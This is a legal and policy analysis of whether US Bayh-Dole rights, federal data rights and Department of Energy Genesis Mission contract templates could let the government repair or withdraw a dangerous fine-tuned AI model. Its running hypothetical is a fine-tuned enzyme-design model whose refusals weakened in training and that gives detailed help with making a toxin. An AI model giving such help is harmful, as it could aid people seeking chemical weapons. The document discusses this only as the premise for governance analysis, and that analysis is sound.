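# Government-Retained Rights in AI Models as a Means of Safety Recall

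## Retained rights, derivative models and recalls: the basic terms

A government-retained right is a right that a government keeps in something another party owns, because public resources helped to make it. It may cover an invention, a dataset, software or, more recently, an AI model. In the United States, these rights come mainly from the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which governs patents on federally funded inventions, and from the contracts under which agencies provide money, data and access to laboratories. Congress designed the act to bring publicly funded research to market while letting the government use what it had paid for. A newer question is whether such rights could also be used to repair or withdraw a dangerous AI model.

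In a hypothetical case, a small company wants a model that helps chemists design enzymes. It starts from a general-purpose model that another firm has published, trains it further on measurements from a Department of Energy laboratory, and covers part of the cost with a federal grant. It posts the result online, where a few thousand people download it. A month later, outside researchers find that the new model gives detailed help with making a toxin, which the original model refused to give. The company is slow to respond. Can the department, which supplied data and money, make the company repair the model or take it back?

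### The Bayh-Dole bargain

Before 1980 the department would probably have owned any patent that came out of the work. The government generally kept title to the inventions it funded, whether the research took place in a federal laboratory or at a university, according to *Technology Transfer* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention for about 20 years. Anyone else needs the owner's permission, called a licence.

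By the late 1970s many officials thought that this arrangement left inventions unused. There was no uniform policy, so companies that wanted to use a government patent had to work through each agency's rules. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (1998) recounts that federal agencies held about 28,000 patents in 1980 and had licensed fewer than 5 percent of them, against 25 to 30 percent of the small number for which the government had let companies keep title. Supporters of the Bayh-Dole Act relied on the low figure, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. *Is Bayh-Dole Good for Developing Countries?* (So, Sampat and colleagues, 2008) points out that the 28,000 were largely patents from Defense Department research that firms had already declined to own, so a low licensing rate is about what one would expect.

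The act reversed the default by letting universities, non-profits and small businesses keep the patents on what they invent with federal research money. A 1987 executive order extended the basic terms to large companies. In return, the recipient has to disclose the invention to the agency within two months of learning of it from the inventor, decide within about two years whether to keep title, apply for a patent and try to bring the invention to market. If it misses these deadlines, the agency can take title. GAO found that in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, recipients kept title to about 56 percent of the inventions they disclosed, declined it for 21 percent and were still deciding on another 18 percent. They most often declined because they saw little commercial potential.

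The government keeps a permanent licence to use the invention without paying. This government-use licence covers only work by the United States or on its behalf. The patent holder can still license the invention to others or refuse to, as *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents* explains.

The funding agency also keeps march-in rights, which let it require the patent's owner to license the invention to someone else, or grant that licence itself. It can use these rights on any of four statutory grounds, one of which is an unmet health or safety need. Agencies have received about a dozen requests to march in and have declined all of them, according to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026).

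One of these rights lets the government use an invention, and the other lets an additional company use it. But the department in the enzyme case wants people to stop using the model or switch to a safer version. Both rights also apply only to a subject invention, meaning a patentable invention that somebody conceived or first made to work in the funded research. A set of laboratory measurements is not a subject invention, and it is far from obvious that a trained model is one.

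### Models, weights and fine-tunes

An AI model of the kind at issue consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. In training, a computer sets the weights by running the model on many examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model and train it further.

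A foundation model is one that its developer has trained on broad material so that others can adapt it to many tasks. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, which resumes training from the finished weights on a smaller, more specialised dataset. This produces a new set of weights, called a derivative model or fine-tune. Government lawyers now use similar terms. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a set of template contracts for AI research, defines a fine-tuned model as a foundation model that somebody has trained further, either on data for a particular task or on data that one of the parties brought. The templates treat weights, like datasets and code, as something that a party can own and license.

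Fine-tuning blends contributions, which complicates ownership. The enzyme company's weights contain most of what the original developer's model had learned, plus whatever the laboratory data added, and usually nobody can identify which part of the file came from the government. Some methods leave the original weights alone and store the changes in a small add-on file, but the add-on does nothing without the original. Blending also affects safety, because a model's refusals are a product of training and further training can weaken them even when nobody intends it. In the enzyme case, the laboratory may have supplied ordinary data and the original developer a well-behaved model, and the danger may have appeared only when the two were combined.

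How the company releases the fine-tune determines how far anyone can change or withdraw it afterwards. A closed model runs only on its provider's servers, so the provider can change it for everybody at once or switch it off. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the provider can replace the version on its website, but downloaded copies go on working as before. The government has itself begun to sponsor open-weight models. The Department of Energy and the company Arcee AI have unveiled Genesis-Science-1, which the department presents as its first open-weight model for scientific research. The department has also invited outsiders to contribute data and fine-tuning to the programme, with deadlines expected every three months.

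### What the public puts in

Public resources reach a model by several routes, and the government's legal position depends heavily on which one the developer used.

Some federal data is free for anyone to use. GAO reports, for example, carry a notice that they are works of the US government and are not protected by copyright in the United States. A company that trains a model on such data signs no agreement through which the government could keep a right in the model. If the enzyme company had used only open data and its own money, the department would have no retained right to invoke, no matter how dangerous the model was.

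A developer must accept conditions before seeing controlled-access data. The laboratory that holds the data can limit who receives it and what they do with it, and can write conditions on the resulting model into the same contract. Those conditions bind the developer, who agreed to them, but do not automatically bind a stranger who later downloads the weights. To bind the stranger, the contract needs a flow-down clause, a term that each party must copy into its own subcontracts and licences, and the stranger must have accepted a licence.

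The federal government provides money under a funding agreement, the grant or contract that sets the terms of the award. Congress wrote the Bayh-Dole Act for this kind of contribution, and the patent rights described above apply whenever the funded work produces a patentable invention. Data and software need separate terms. The Department of Energy's templates cover patents and data in separate appendices, and an award may combine a standard patent clause with either open or proprietary terms for data.

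A national laboratory can also let a team use its supercomputers, since training a large model takes more hardware than most universities own. About 278 teams were due to receive access to a federal platform that includes such machines, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). Users must follow the facility's rules while using the machines. The laboratory has strong control over a project during training because it can cut off access, but it has much less control once the team has taken the finished weights elsewhere.

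A single model may draw on all of these and on private resources. Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have put AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion into the same federal effort (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The more contributors a model has, the harder it is to argue that any one of them should control all of it.

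### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the federal effort, the Genesis Mission, on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363 (White House, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025), and the Department of Energy leads it. The order calls for a platform to train scientific foundation models and build AI agents that test hypotheses. The platform would connect the national laboratories' supercomputers to federal scientific datasets, which the order describes as the largest such collection in the world. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

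The Genesis Mission executive order directs the Secretary of Energy to draw up standard data-use and model-sharing agreements and to set clear policies on who owns and may license the resulting intellectual property. The order does not settle those questions itself, and it has no provision specifically on fine-tuned models. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) observe in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that an executive order can assign work to agencies but cannot supply new funding or legal authority. The law firm Orrick's *Trump Launches AI “Genesis Mission”* (2025) adds that this one imposes no obligations on private companies. Any right the government holds in a partner's model therefore has to rest on an existing statute or a contract the partner signed.

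Lawyers noticed the gap within three weeks of the order. In *Genesis Mission*, Sheppeard (2025) asked who owns a model derived from another, who may license a fine-tune and who controls a model once it has been trained on federal data. Sheppeard predicted that the department's standard agreements would decide these matters in practice. The prediction was reasonable, since the templates the department posted in July 2026 let the parties choose among three ownership arrangements for a fine-tune's weights.

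By then the questions applied to many real projects. The programme's first year took in 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), and the October round alone gave $159 million to twelve of them. One of the twelve, at the University of Washington, is building tools to predict and design enzymes. Another, at the University of California San Diego, will make a database of RNA structures five times larger for training models. The department also adapts commercial systems for its own use. Its *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes reasoning models that the department has tuned and agents that run on top of the best models from US industry. Fine-tuning with federal data and money, the situation of the invented enzyme company, has therefore become routine, though nothing here suggests that any of these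 projects is dangerous.

### Fixes, withdrawals and the four requirements of a recall

A recall is an ordered or agreed action to deal with a product already in use. It can be a fix, which repairs the product and leaves it in service, or a withdrawal, which takes it out of service. Both are technically simple for a closed model, because the provider can change the weights, add a filter or shut the model down. For an open-weight model, a fix means publishing corrected weights and getting people to switch to them, and a withdrawal means removing the download page and getting people to delete their copies. If the model could help someone make a toxin, honest chemists would prefer a fix because they would keep a useful tool, but people who wanted the toxin would ignore either kind of recall.

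For a legal power to work as a recall, it has to meet four requirements:

1. The power must cover the product. A right in a patent is no help if the model embodies no patented invention, and a right in a dataset may end at the dataset.
2. It must allow an order to stop or repair. A permission to use the model, or a claim to royalties, leaves the dangerous version where it is.
3. It must come with a way of finding the copies, including further fine-tunes that other people have made from the first one.
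4. The authority must be able to use it in time, before the harm is done or the copies have spread too far.

A power must meet every one of these requirements to work as a recall. Suppose the enzyme company did patent something, which would satisfy the first. The department would still have to learn of the patent and connect it to the grant, and the existing records are imperfect. GAO found that some patents that may involve funded inventions do not mention federal support or name the wrong funding agreement. Even a flawless record of inventions would not list the people who had downloaded a file. A recipient also has two months to disclose an invention and two years to decide whether to keep it. Those periods suit a drug or a battery that will take years to reach the market, but the model in the hypothetical case had a few thousand users in its first month.

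Statutes and contracts establish what a power covers and what orders it allows, at least on paper. A contract template is weaker evidence than a signed agreement because the parties negotiate the final terms. The march-in petitions show how agencies have used their discretion when asked to act, but most concerned the prices of drugs and other medical technologies, so they bear only indirectly on an unsafe AI model. Interviews, public comments and patent counts can help explain the agencies' reluctance to march in, but they cannot measure the effects of a march-in because no agency has ever carried one out.

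There are fewer cases in which an authority revoked a licence or had a model deleted, but they provide more direct evidence. They show that such an order is possible and which legal power supported it, but not how often it would succeed. Comparison with product regulation, where recalls are an established tool, shows what a regulator has that a funding agency lacks. Technical experiments address the third requirement, and partly the fourth, by testing whether anyone can trace a derivative model to its source or repair it after release. If neither can be done for weights that thousands of people have already copied, better legal drafting will not change that.

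## What federal law lets the government do with a model it helped to pay for

March-in looks like the most promising of the government's rights in the enzyme case, because one of its four grounds concerns health or safety. To use it, the Department of Energy would first have to identify an invention in the model.

### Whether weights are an invention

The Bayh-Dole Act defines an invention as a new plant variety or anything that is or may be patentable or otherwise protectable under title 35 of the US Code, the patent statute. Copyright, trade secrets and data therefore fall outside the definition.

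A subject invention must also come from work under a funding agreement, a term the act limits to contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. *Bayh-Dole Regulations*, the National Institutes of Health's copy of the implementing rules, excludes fellowships and training grants, so the government gets no rights in what a doctoral student invents on a federal fellowship. The Department of Energy's AI templates are for other transactions, a category of agreement that Congress created so that agencies could depart from standard terms. Bayh-Dole rights apply to those awards only if the parties write them in.

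Even if the enzyme company has an ordinary grant, its weights are a poor candidate for a patent, which can protect only a process, a machine, a manufactured article or a composition of matter. In *Digitech v. Electronics for Imaging* (2014), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that data without a physical form is none of these. The company might instead patent its training method, but the same court made that harder in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), when it rejected patents that applied ordinary machine learning to the scheduling of broadcasts and live events. Fine-tuning a published model on new measurements with standard tools closely resembles what those patents described.

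A patent on a new training method would also cover the wrong activity for a recall, because people who download and run the finished weights do not carry out the training method and so do not need a licence to it. A patent on a system that runs the model, or on a way of using it to design enzymes, would come closer to covering what these people do.

Copyright suits a computer file better, but whether it covers weights is unsettled. It protects original works by human authors, and a training program sets the weights automatically. A developer can argue that people chose the data, the model's design and the training settings, and that copyright already protects the machine-readable version of a program. But that version is a mechanical translation of code that a person wrote, while the weights are not a translation of any human-written text.

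Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It works well for a closed model but stops applying once the owner posts the weights for anyone to download. The secret also belongs to the company, so it gives the department no rights. Weights fit most easily into the category of data, which federal contract rules define as recorded information in any form. The government's rights in data come from separate rules, and those rights have the same weakness as march-in rights when somebody needs to stop a model.

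### Why march-in adds a supplier and does not remove one

Section 203 of the patent statute, the U.S. Code's *March-in rights* provision, lets the funding agency require a licence if it finds that one of four conditions makes this necessary:

1. The owner has not taken effective steps to bring the invention into practical use in a given field, and is unlikely to do so within a reasonable time.
2. There are health or safety needs that the owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy.
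3. Federal regulations set requirements for public use that the owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy.
4. The owner has failed to obtain a required promise to manufacture in the United States, or an exclusive licensee has broken that promise.

Whatever the ground, the remedy is a licence for a "responsible applicant" on reasonable terms. The section does not let the agency order the owner to stop selling the product, change it or warn its users. It also gives the agency no power over ordinary users and non-exclusive licensees, which in the enzyme case means everyone who downloaded the model.

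This remedy shows what Congress meant by "health or safety needs". A company satisfies a need by supplying something, and if it supplies too little, as when a manufacturer cannot produce a vaccine fast enough, a second supplier can make up the difference. If the product itself is dangerous, a second supplier of the same product makes matters worse. Federal efforts to clarify march-in have concerned price, not dangerous products. The Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, dropped a proposed rule on march-in based solely on price, according to the Federal Register (2023), and then drafted guidance on price that GAO found was still unfinished in December 2025.

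An agency could take a less direct approach and license a safer version. It would argue that chemists need a tool for designing enzymes that does not also help people make toxins, and that another developer could meet this need where the company's model does not. The wording of the second ground could support that argument. The agency would still need a developer that wanted the licence, which would cover only use of the patented invention, not the weights, the training data or the company's know-how. If the company had posted its weights, the developer could download and repair them, subject to the company's other rights. If the company had kept them on its own servers, the developer might have to start again. Either way, the dangerous version would remain available, and the people most likely to misuse it would have no reason to switch.

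The agency can also demand an exclusive licence rather than a non-exclusive one. In ordinary patent practice, an exclusive licensee can stop everyone else from using the invention, including the patent's owner, unless the owner has kept the right to keep using it. The department could in theory make the enzyme company give a more careful rival the exclusive right to use the invention for enzyme design, and the rival could then sue to stop use of the dangerous version. Section 200 of the act offers some support for this, since it lists among the act's objectives protecting the public against "nonuse or unreasonable use of inventions".

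I would be a stretch to build a recall on this.

The agency would have to show that an exclusive licence was necessary to meet the need, even though a non-exclusive one would usually put the same safer product on the market. A new exclusive licence also generally leaves earlier licences in force. Apache 2.0, a common licence for open-weight models, gives every recipient a perpetual patent licence, so people who had already downloaded the model under it could keep using the invention. No court has considered the argument, because no agency has ever used its march-in rights.

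### Procedure and appeals

*Exercise of march-in rights*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, sets out the march-in procedure. An agency that learns of a possible reason to march in must first write to the patent's owner and ask for an informal consultation. If the owner does not respond within 30 days, the agency may start a formal proceeding. If they consult, the agency has 120 days to start the proceeding or tell the owner in writing that it will not.

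A formal proceeding starts with a notice that gives the agency's reasons and the fields in which it may require a licence. The owner then has 30 days to object. If the objection raises a genuine dispute about important facts, an official must conduct fact-finding, where the owner can bring a lawyer, present witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. Both sides get 30 days to submit written arguments on the findings, and the owner can ask for an oral hearing. The head of the agency or a delegate has 90 days after the fact-finding or the hearing, whichever is later, to decide. If they miss that deadline, the proceeding ends and the agency can never march in on the same facts and reasons.

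The consultation request, the agency's choice, the objection and the final decision can take up to 270 days in total, not counting fact-finding, which has no deadline. An agency could complete its own steps almost immediately, but in a disputed case it would still have to give the owner 30 days to object and 30 days to argue about the findings. The regulation makes no exception for emergencies, even in a case like the hypothetical one, where a few thousand people had the model within a month.

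An owner that loses can petition the Court of Federal Claims within 60 days. Whether the licence takes effect in the meantime depends on which text governs. The U.S. Code suspends the agency's decision during appeals only if it rests on the first or third ground (failure to bring the invention into use, or unmet requirements for public use), so a decision on health or safety could take effect at once. The eCFR suspends a decision against the owner until the appeals are over, whatever the ground.

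A regulation cannot override a statute, but these two texts do not strictly contradict each other. Congress required a suspension on two grounds, did not forbid one on the others, and left the procedure to regulations. An owner could reasonably insist on the suspension provided for in the regulation. An agency could reply that Congress limited the requirement to two grounds because it meant urgent health decisions to take effect immediately. The Commerce Department, which delegates the rule-making to NIST, could settle the matter by amending one paragraph. A second supplier could then get a licence sooner, but the licence would still not be an order to stop.

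### The limits of the government's own licence

The government-use licence in section 202(c)(4) of the act does not depend on a finding, hearing or deadline. It is non-transferable, and because it is irrevocable, the government can keep using the invention even if the owner objects.

Courts have read the licence broadly when the government is the user. The University of South Florida owned a patent on mice for Alzheimer's research and sued for compensation because the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit institute, bred and used such mice for the government. After a trial, Campbell-Smith (2022) held in *University of South Florida, Board of Trustees v. The United States* that the licence covered the work, and the Federal Circuit upheld her judgment in *University of South Florida Board of Trustees v. United States* (2024). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its commentary *Federal Circuit Hints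 at the Scope of Government's License Rights* (2024), infers that the licence may extend to inventive work done before the parties signed the funding agreement. If the enzyme company had made its invention shortly before its grant began, the department might therefore still have a licence.

Northwestern University sued Moderna in October 2024 over three patents on vaccine-delivery technology, and a judge let most of the suit proceed in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Moderna Must Face Northwestern Patent Suit Over Covid Vaccine* (2025). Moderna had supplied Covid-19 vaccine under federal contracts and argued that the university's licence to the government therefore protected it too. It lost that argument in 2026, as Law360's *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna* reports. The outcome fits the wording of the Bayh-Dole licence, which covers a contractor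 only when it acts for or on behalf of the United States, not whenever it sells to the government.

Moderna also relied on a different law, section 1498 of title 28, which applies even where the government has no licence. If a contractor uses somebody's patent for the government and with its authorisation or consent, the patent's owner cannot sue the contractor and must seek compensation from the United States. Northwestern University (2026) argued in a brief to the court that this protection covered only the small number of doses that went directly to the government, out of more than 500 million. The contract described the doses as being for the government "and the US population".

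Another judge had already decided the same point against Moderna in a suit by Arbutus, a rival with its own delivery patents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware issued that opinion, *Memorandum*, on 2 February 2026, just before trial. IPWatchdog's *Judge Wolson Issues Key Summary Judgment Ruling on Eve of Trial* (2026) lists the meaning of "for the Government" first among its key rulings. The Federal Circuit may reject that reading. At the appeal hearing, one of its judges repeatedly asked why Moderna's vaccine work was not for the government, according to Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'*.

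If the appeal court adopts the broader reading, an agency could more easily commission a safer model for the general public without the patent owner's consent, though it would have to pay compensation afterwards. Perrone (2022) argues that march-in and the government's licence give the public little recourse, and proposes making the licence transferable, which would have a similar effect. Both changes would let more people use an invention, whereas a recall has to reduce the number who can.

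### Rights in funded data and software

The government has a stronger claim to weights through its data rights than through its patent rights. The main rule for grants is section 200.315 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A recipient may claim copyright in what it produces, but the agency keeps a royalty-free, irrevocable right to reproduce, publish or otherwise use the work for federal purposes and to authorise others to do so. A separate paragraph gives the government similar rights in data produced under the award, so the department could claim rights in the enzyme company's weights even if a court decided that copyright did not protect them.

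The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs purchases under federal contracts, has a standard data clause (52.227-14) that gives the government "unlimited rights" in data a contractor first produces under the contract, so the government may use, alter and publish the data for any purpose. If the contractor claims copyright in software with the agency's permission, the government gets a narrower licence that does not allow it to distribute copies to the public. Whether a model's weights count as software can therefore affect whether the government may distribute them. The clause defines software mainly as instructions that make a computer perform an operation, and a database as recorded information for a computer to store and process. A file of weights looks more like a database, although a developer could argue that it determines what the computer does just as instructions would.

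If the department had a copy of the weights and unlimited rights in them, it could train the model to refuse requests about toxins and publish the corrected version itself, without waiting for the enzyme company. But the award may never have required the company to hand over the weights. The department may also lack the rights it needs, because the fine-tuned model contains what the original developer's model had learned. The FAR clause protects data that a company developed at its own expense, and a grant to the enzyme company cannot give away the original developer's rights. This second problem would largely disappear if the original developer had released its model under a permissive licence.

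The department still could not use its data rights to make anyone delete the old version. Those rights only permit the department itself to copy and publish. The grant rule also lets the agency require recipients to put their works in public repositories, which tends to widen release. Under the FAR clause, the contractor may publish what it produces unless federal law or the contract provides otherwise. An agency can therefore use the contract to forbid a release in advance, but only if someone thinks of the danger while drafting it.

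The government has no copyright licence to withdraw for data it produces itself, because section 105 of the Copyright Act rules out US copyright in works that federal employees prepare as part of their official duties. Contractors run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, and their staff are not federal employees, so a contractor can hold copyright in a report or a program. This makes little difference to the enzyme measurements, because a measured reaction rate is a fact and copyright does not protect facts. A laboratory's control over a model trained on its measurements therefore has to come from the conditions it sets on access.

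### Ownership as a power to exclude

A patent's owner, unlike a licensee, can forbid others to use the invention. The government can become the owner in several ways, including when a funding recipient misses the deadline for disclosing an invention. Under the standard patent clause, a recipient that loses title for another reason, such as deciding not to keep the patent, retains a licence to use the invention, but one that missed the disclosure deadline does not. The agency could then ask a court to order the recipient to stop using the invention.

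Agencies have taken title in this way. In *Campbell Plastics v. Brownlee* (2004), the Federal Circuit upheld the Army's claim to an invention from work on protective masks because the contractor had mentioned parts of it in progress reports but never properly disclosed it. Because the penalty applies only to missing paperwork, a company that disclosed its invention promptly and then released a harmful model would keep its patent.

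On 8 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard University that his department would take title to inventions that Harvard had not disclosed or claimed in time, and would begin licensing other Harvard patents to third parties. *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, an analysis by the law firm MBHB, calls this the first meaningful use of either power since 1980, but that overlooks the Army's success in *Campbell Plastics*. The analysis also describes how Harvard could respond. The Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, so if patents count as property for this purpose, the government could have to pay their market value when it takes full title.

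A compulsory licence leaves the owner with something, so a court would weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. MBHB thinks all three favour Harvard, because the powers had gone unused for decades and the department had singled out one university. The government's best reply is that Harvard accepted these conditions when it accepted the money. That reply seems strong where an agency enforces a disclosure deadline in the recipient's own agreement, but it would be weaker if the agency searched for a missed deadline because it wanted to suppress a model for some other reason.

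Even a successful claim to title would probably come too late for the enzyme model. If the company never disclosed its invention, it may never have applied for a patent either, and the department would have to file the application itself. In the United States, an inventor generally has one year to apply after making an invention public, which the company may have done by posting the model. The Patent Office then often takes two years or more to grant a patent, and the department cannot sue anyone for infringement until it does. Once it had the patent, the department would have to identify each downloader and persuade a court to grant an injunction, and a US patent would not bind users abroad.

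An agency can also arrange to own inventions from the start. In "exceptional circumstances" (Federal Register, 2018), it may restrict or remove a recipient's right to keep title if it finds that this would better serve the act's objectives. The Department of Energy used this provision in 2021 to attach stricter domestic manufacturing terms to its science and energy awards. It could try something similar for high-risk AI research, though it would have to justify the decision and the recipient could appeal. For large companies, a 1974 energy research law already gives the government title to inventions from the department's contracts unless the department waives it.

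When the government licenses an invention it owns, section 209 of the patent statute requires the licence to let the agency end it on certain grounds. These include the licensee's failure to bring the invention into use, a broken promise to manufacture in the United States, an antitrust violation, and the need to meet public-use requirements in federal regulations issued after the licence was granted. Danger to the public is not one of these grounds, but the licensing regulations also let an agency end a licence for a substantial breach of its terms. An agency could therefore make it a term of the licence that the licensee test its models and repair dangerous ones, and end the licence if the licensee did not.

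The procedure for ending a licence is much shorter than march-in. Under section 404.10 of title 37 of the federal regulations, the agency sends written notice to the licensee and any sublicensee on record, who then have 30 days to fix the breach or show why the licence should continue. The licensee can appeal. A company that repairs its model within the 30 days keeps its licence, so the threat of losing it may be enough to bring about a fix. This is the patent route closest to a recall, but it works only if the company needs a government-owned invention and the agency has already written the safety term into the licence.

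### The enzyme case, right by right

The table shows how each right applies to the enzyme company's fine-tune, assuming that the federal grant is an ordinary one with no special terms about AI and that anyone can download the weights.

| Right | Does it cover the weights? | Does it permit an order to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| March-in | Only where making or using the model involves a subject invention | No. The agency can license another supplier; an exclusive licence that shut out the company is an untested possibility |
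| Government-use licence | Only where making or using the model involves a subject invention | No. The government can use the invention itself or through others acting for it |
| Rights in funded data and software | Probably, for what the company produced under the grant, but not for the original developer's contribution | No. The government could publish a corrected version if it had a copy and the necessary rights |
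| Federal works without copyright | No | No |
| Title after a failure to disclose | Only a patentable invention that the model uses, and not the file itself | Yes, through a court, once the government has a patent |
| Ending a licence to a government-owned invention | Only where the company needs that invention to make or use the model | Yes, on the listed grounds or for breach of a safety term; a court would have to enforce it against anyone who carried on |

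## What government AI agreements say about fine-tuned models

An agency can use a contract to get more control over a model than the statutes give it. On 2 July 2026 the Department of Energy posted the sample agreements it uses to negotiate Genesis Mission awards, and they address fine-tuned models directly. They require a safety review before some releases, require the parties to keep records, and give the department several ways to end an award. None of them lets anyone order that a model be repaired or withdrawn because it is unsafe.

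### Two layers of contract

The recipient of an award signs a funding agreement with the department that covers money, deadlines, patents and data. The project team's members then sign a project agreement among themselves. If a national laboratory is on the team, the project agreement normally consists of a short "bridge agreement" and a longer data use agreement. The data use agreement, which is between the laboratory and the company, contains the rules on fine-tunes and almost all the rules on AI safety. The department has to approve material changes to it but does not sign it. If the enzyme company broke a safety term, the claim would therefore belong to the laboratory, and the bridge agreement would require the two to try to settle the dispute themselves and then go to mediation.

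The definitions follow the same division. The funding agreement defines an "AI artifact" to include weights, datasets, code and outputs, but it does not define a fine-tuned model, high-risk AI or a safety incident. The data use agreement defines high-risk AI as systems whose misuse or failure could materially affect safety, security, critical infrastructure, biosafety or national security. A model that gives detailed help with making a toxin clearly meets that definition.

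These are templates, so a signed agreement could add a recall term that they lack or drop a safety term that they include. The department gives applicants editable copies, leaves bracketed passages for the parties to settle, and lists optional attachments, including a safety plan that could set conditions for release.

Fermilab's *Clause H.46* (2026) is firmer evidence because it is part of the contract under which a company runs the particle physics laboratory. The laboratory must copy the clause's requirements into every Genesis Mission subcontract. The clause repeats the templates' data rights and limits on foreign transfers almost word for word, and adds no terms on testing, repairing or withdrawing a model.

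### Who owns a fine-tune and who may release it

The Department of Energy's data use agreement offers three ways to divide ownership of a fine-tune:

- **Option A.** The party that does the fine-tuning owns the new weights. Any use or distribution stays subject to the licence conditions of the foundation model and of other "background" material, meaning whatever a party owned or controlled before the agreement.
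- **Option B.** The laboratory and the company own the weights jointly.
- **Option C.** The laboratory owns the model's architecture and training code, and the company owns the weights for the specific task. Each licenses its part to the other for government purposes and for the project.

Under US copyright law, either co-owner of a work can normally use it, and license it non-exclusively, without the other's consent, so joint ownership would usually not give the laboratory a veto. Option C would give the laboratory little in the enzyme case, because the company took its architecture from another firm's published model.

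Under all three options, the government keeps an irrevocable licence to copy, adapt and distribute the copyrightable works the project produces. Both versions of the patent terms also include march-in rights on the usual four grounds.

The templates improve the department's position in one way, because their sample milestones require the company to provide the model through the American Science Cloud, the department's shared platform for scientific data and models. An ordinary grant may never require the company to hand over its weights. With a copy on its own platform, the department could retrain the model and replace the dangerous version there. It might not be free to publish the result, since the company can mark its weights as protected data for about five years, and the government must then keep them confidential. That protection lapses if the company publishes the weights itself,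 so in the enzyme case the department could release a repaired version if the original developer's licence allowed it.

The parties also choose who may deploy the finished model. In one version, the company receives a paid-up, irrevocable licence to copy, adapt and distribute everything the project developed, for the purpose of deploying its models in the United States. In the other, the department and the laboratory receive that licence, and the company may use the model but share it only with its own contractors, under a confidentiality agreement. The second version is much better suited to a recall, because the department and the laboratory could keep the model closed, but a company that hopes to sell a product has good reason to insist on the first.

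### Revoking the licence to the underlying model

The most promising basis for a recall in the templates is a combination of two terms. Each party licenses its background material to the others for the project only, and can revoke that licence. Under Option A, a fine-tune stays subject to the underlying licence conditions. If a laboratory supplied a foundation model and a company's fine-tune of it proved dangerous, the laboratory could revoke the model's licence. The company would then have to stop using the fine-tune, because it consists mostly of the laboratory's weights.

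The company would argue that its licence to deploy the project's models is irrevocable, so the laboratory cannot end that permission by revoking the licence to what is inside them. Courts sometimes accept this kind of argument and treat a licence as including any other rights of the licensor that the licensee needs to exercise it. They also take the word "irrevocable" seriously. In *Nano-Proprietary v. Canon* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a perpetual and irrevocable patent licence survived even a material breach by the licensee.

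The wording of the Department of Energy's template nevertheless favours the laboratory. The deployment licence covers only what the parties develop under the agreement, and the foundation model existed before it. Another term forbids continued use of background material after the project ends without a separate licence. On the better reading, the irrevocable licence covers what the project added, and the company needs further permission to use the underlying model, which the laboratory can still withhold.

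The same reading makes the revocable licence less useful for recall, because the licence covers only work on the project and never allowed the company to sell or publish the fine-tune. To do either, the company must obtain a separate licence to the foundation model, and the terms of that licence determine whether anyone can later recall the fine-tune. Few companies would build a product on permission that a laboratory could cancel at will. If the foundation model is available under Apache 2.0, the permission is irrevocable.

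The power to cut off users belongs to the foundation model's owner. In the enzyme case, that is the original developer, which has no contract with the department. The developer's licence might let it cut off users who break its safety rules, but the department could only ask it to do so.

The laboratory does own the measurements in the enzyme case. A dataset counts as background material, and Option A makes a fine-tune subject to the licence conditions of all background material. The laboratory could withdraw permission to use the measurements and argue that the company must stop using the weights trained on them. The company would reply that it stopped using the measurements when training ended, and that their licence set no condition on the resulting model. The company probably has the better argument, because the template defines a fine-tuned model as derived from a foundation model, not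 from the data. The laboratory could fix this by adding a sentence to its data licence that sets a condition on models trained on the data.

Even a successful revocation would bind only the company, and not the few thousand people who had already downloaded the weights.

### Safety terms before and after release

Most of the data use agreement's safety requirements apply before release. If a model could enable harmful capabilities such as pathogen design or chemical weapons, the laboratory and the company must carry out a safety assessment and red-team testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior from the model. A company that posted such a model without this testing would breach the agreement. The laboratory and the company must also follow a risk-management plan and publish a model card that lists known risks and recommended safeguards. They must coordinate before any distribution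 outside the project, which must also comply with the safety terms.

The agreement sets no threshold that the model must meet in testing, requires no outside tester and gives the department no vote on the release. The parties "may" restrict a high-risk model or keep it from the public. If they release it, they must add usage restrictions and technical safeguards in proportion to the risk. A team could find in testing that the enzyme model sometimes helps with toxins, add a filter and a usage policy, post the weights and argue that it had complied. Anyone who downloaded the weights could then run them without the filter.

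The main term that applies after release is incident response. Each party must promptly report "security incidents affecting AI Artifacts" to the other, and the two must coordinate a remedy. Theft of the weights would clearly qualify. A model explaining how to make a toxin is harder to call a security incident, because nobody has broken into anything. Adding the words "or safety" would matter, because if the term covered such cases, the coordinated remedy could well include a corrected version of the model.

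The funding agreement partly fills the gap. It requires the recipient to tell the department as soon as possible about serious problems, including any incident likely to attract media attention, and to say what it will do to fix them. The department would probably hear about the toxin problem, but it could not choose the remedy. The recipient must also indemnify the government against claims arising from the project, which gives the recipient a financial reason to fix the model voluntarily.

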